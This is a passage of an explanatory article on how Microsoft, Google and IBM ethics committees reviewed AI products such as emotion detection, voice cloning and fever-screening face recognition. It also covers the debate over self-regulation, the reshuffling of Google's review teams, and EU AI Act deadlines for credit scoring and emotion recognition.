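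Microsoft went further than Google. In June 2022 it announced that Azure Face, its face-analysis service, would stop inferring emotional states. Barrett and colleagues had earlier used Microsoft's emotion software as an example of the belief they were criticising, because the company's website described emotions such as anger and happiness as "cross-culturally and universally communicated" through particular expressions.

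*Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* (Haynes, 2022) quotes Microsoft's reasons for phasing out emotion measurement. The company cited privacy concerns, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of generalizing the link between facial expressions and emotions across uses, regions and groups of people. It also warned that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The point about regions resembles the ATRC's reason, but Microsoft applied it to a feature that customers were already using.

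Microsoft closed emotion detection to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. At the same time, it retired its ratings for gender, age, hair, make-up and smiling, so it also removed the kind of description that Google had proposed as a safer alternative to emotion labels.

Microsoft kept these capabilities for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, its app for people who are blind or have low vision. Someone who cannot see a friend's face may find a guess at the friend's expression useful even if it is sometimes wrong, and can ask the friend if it seems wrong. The provider of a general-purpose service has much less control over how the ratings are used. Customers could use them to sort holiday photos or to monitor their employees' moods, which EU law now mostly bans.

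## Microsoft, IBM and the argument over companies reviewing themselves

Microsoft set up its AI ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The three companies acknowledged to Reuters that around 2016 they were launching chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards and dealing with misuse or biased results in later updates. Reuters described two decisions by Google and one each by Microsoft and IBM.

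### Microsoft's voice-copying software

Microsoft developed Custom Neural Voice, software that can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore the speech of people with impairments, but it could also help someone fake a politician's words. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said the company had to balance that benefit against such risks.

A panel called Sensitive Uses, made up of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering, debated the voice-copying software for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It approved a full release in February 2021, with conditions. Microsoft must verify that people have consented to having their voices copied, and a team that includes "Responsible AI Champs", who are trained in company policy, must approve purchases.

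Microsoft's conditions fit the risk, because much of the harm comes from copying a voice without permission, and Microsoft can check for permission before it sells. Google's Lemonaid committee had no similar check, since a loan applicant's consent would not have removed the bias from a bank's records. Even for voices, consent is an incomplete safeguard, because an actor might agree to be copied without foreseeing everything the customer would make the copy say.

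### IBM's refusal to adapt face recognition

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise its face-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, a group of about 20 department leaders, declined. Christina Montgomery, the board's co-chair, said it had concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

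Of the four decisions, only IBM's has a published reason that compares the proposed system with what the client could do without it. An employee at a door can check visitors for masks and take their temperatures without recording anyone's face. The argument is weaker for a crowded railway station, where checking everyone by hand would be slow. Reuters did not report where the client wanted to use the system.

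Six months later, IBM announced it was discontinuing its face-recognition service. By September 2021 the board had begun discussing implants and wearable devices that connect computers to brains. Montgomery said these could help people with impaired movement, but warned that hackers could manipulate thoughts.

### The four decisions side by side

| Who decided | Proposal | Published reason | Result |
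|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Lemonaid committee | Custom AI to help a financial firm choose borrowers | The system might repeat past discrimination | Refused in October 2020, with a pause on similar deals |
| Google's ATRC and Iced Tea | 13 more emotion labels for Cloud Vision | Cultures link facial cues to different feelings, among other reasons | Blocked, while the four older labels stayed |
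| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | It could restore speech but also enable deepfakes | Released in February 2021 with conditions |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Face recognition adapted to spot fevers and masks | Manual checks would be enough and less intrusive | Refused |

The companies' own executives and staff made all four decisions, and the companies chose which ones to discuss with reporters. In each example, a committee held something back. The examples don't include a committee approving a product that later did harm, which is the kind of case a company has least reason to volunteer.

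### The case for outside oversight

Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not be alone in making decisions with such broad consequences. They argued that an internal committee cannot be truly independent and that competition limits how much a company will disclose. Jascha Galaski of Civil Liberties Union for Europe favored external oversight.

Galaski said that if the committees became really transparent and independent, they could be better than any other solution, but called that utopian and unrealistic. Galaski did not explain why they might be better. One possible reason is that a company's own reviewers can see a product months before its release and have engineers change it, while a regulator may not see it until it goes on sale.

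Google's reviewers did consult outsiders. Frey wrote in 2020 that human rights assessments from organisations such as BSR, which advises companies on social responsibility, had helped them "tremendously". However, she said the committees' standing members came from across Google, and no published account mentions an outside adviser having a vote on whether to approve a product.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had held hearings on algorithmic discrimination in finance and housing, said that when a company is asked to give up profit for a social goal, it asks about its shareholders and competitors. Suppose three cloud companies could each build the same credit system for a bank. If two refuse, they lose revenue, the third wins the contract, and borrowers still face the same system. A law that binds all three removes that disadvantage.

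Foster also expected technology firms to stay out of some very sensitive areas until there were clear rules. Google's pause on credit projects partly fits that prediction, although Lemonaid was waiting for research on bias, not for legislation.

### The companies' reply

The three companies said they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to car safety rules and considered essential for customer and public confidence. They also wanted the rules to be flexible enough to keep up with new technology and the dilemmas it creates.

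Those two wishes conflict to some extent. A ban on reading employees' emotions is clear, but it also prohibits any future system that does this well. A duty to avoid unfair bias can cover systems nobody has invented yet, but someone has to decide what counts as unfair, and if the company still decides, the activists' objection applies again.

The companies also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. Frey had cited a survey in which over 90% of business executives reported ethical problems when adopting AI, and 40% of those abandoned the project. A supplier that prevents such problems should keep more sales. This gives suppliers a good reason to avoid harms that embarrass customers, but a weaker reason to protect other people. A bank could be happy with a credit model that wrongly rejected some applicants, who might never learn why. Google's refusal meant giving up a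 potentially lucrative market, which suggests it acted more on principle than financial interest, unless it feared a scandal that would have cost more.

Frey defended not publishing every decision partly by citing Google's privacy commitments. These justify withholding a client's name or business plans, but not the outcome and the reasons, which Google and IBM both gave Reuters without naming the clients. She also argued that no decision would ever get everyone's approval, so explaining the process mattered more. But outsiders can't tell from an explanation of the process whether Google followed it.

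### What happened to Google's review bodies

Paresh Dave, one of the two reporters on the 2021 investigation, was at Wired by January 2024. In his *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024), four people familiar with the changes said that the Responsible Innovation team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the leader was the team's founder, Jen Gennai, and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety.

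DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a second team, an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people, from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation as part of a reorganisation in early September. The move brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

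Responsible Innovation had also been part of global affairs, through the compliance office it joined in 2022. Reviewers there are further from product managers with launch deadlines, which may help them say no. But they share a division with people whose job is to influence governments and who may not want an awkward finding to become public. The two moves don't prove that reviews became weaker, but they do show that Google's management can rearrange its reviewers when it likes, which supports the activists' claim that the reviewers are not independent.

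What happened to the ATRC, the executive panel that ruled on emotion detection, is unknown. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, omits the panel from its description of how the company now governs AI. The AGI Futures Council, which could be mistaken for a successor, makes recommendations about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, and Google does not describe it as ruling on individual products.

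The report offers some evidence against the charge that Google does everything in private. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to models, and obtained assessments of its Gemini 3 model from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. It also published its reasons for judging Gemini 3 safe to release. In 2025, an internal Google team ran more than 350 exercises in which testers tried to make the company's AI misbehave.

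Google now gets more outside scrutiny than Reuters described in 2021, but it focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An evaluator who tests whether Gemini can help a hacker would learn nothing about a contract to score a bank's borrowers. In its account of the reviews, Google does not say how many projects it refused or give an example.

### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

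In February 2025 Google replaced the AI Principles with a shorter text and removed the list of four kinds of application it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The new text refers instead to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The revised principles still commit Google to avoiding unfair bias, so the revision did not directly remove the basis for the credit refusal. It matters more for the argument about self-regulation, because the exclusions were the part of the principles that outsiders could check most easily. A contract to build a weapon would have been a fairly obvious breach, while a failure to exercise appropriate oversight is much harder to show. Google made the promises voluntarily and could withdraw them without anyone else's agreement. Google's *Responsible AI Progress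 Report* (2025), published the same month, says that its approach has "evolved over the years" and describes methods for mapping, measuring and managing risks. These methods can improve a product that Google has decided to build, but they don't commit Google to rejecting any particular product.

### What EU law requires for credit scoring

Reuters reported in 2021 that the EU's AI Act was on track to pass the following year, but the EU didn't publish the final law until July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page classes credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as high-risk. The law allows such systems but imposes duties on the companies behind them, including risk management, data governance and human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

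None of those duties applied to credit scoring in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For stand-alone systems, including those that affect access to essential services, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

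One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards that companies could follow to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

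Lemonaid turned down its client about seven years before these duties are due to begin. Its pause was stricter than the Act, which would let Google build the system if the system met the requirements. But the Act also covers models that banks build for themselves, which Google's pause did not. The Act's credit category covers only the scoring of individual people, so a system that judges companies for a business lender would generally fall outside it.

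### What EU law bans in emotion recognition

Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Other uses are lawful but high-risk, and the duties for high-risk uses also start in December 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the Act's transparency rules have required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it.

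Google can therefore still offer Cloud Vision's four emotion ratings in the EU, but an employer who used them to track staff moods would probably break the law. Under the Act's introductory text, detecting a smile or a frown does not count as inferring an emotion unless someone uses the expression to infer one. Google's reviewers proposed nearly the same distinction in 2021, when they considered replacing the four ratings.

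The ban probably would not cover the call-centre project that Google declined, because the project would have judged the stress of callers, not employees. If so, Google's reviewers refused something that EU law still permits.
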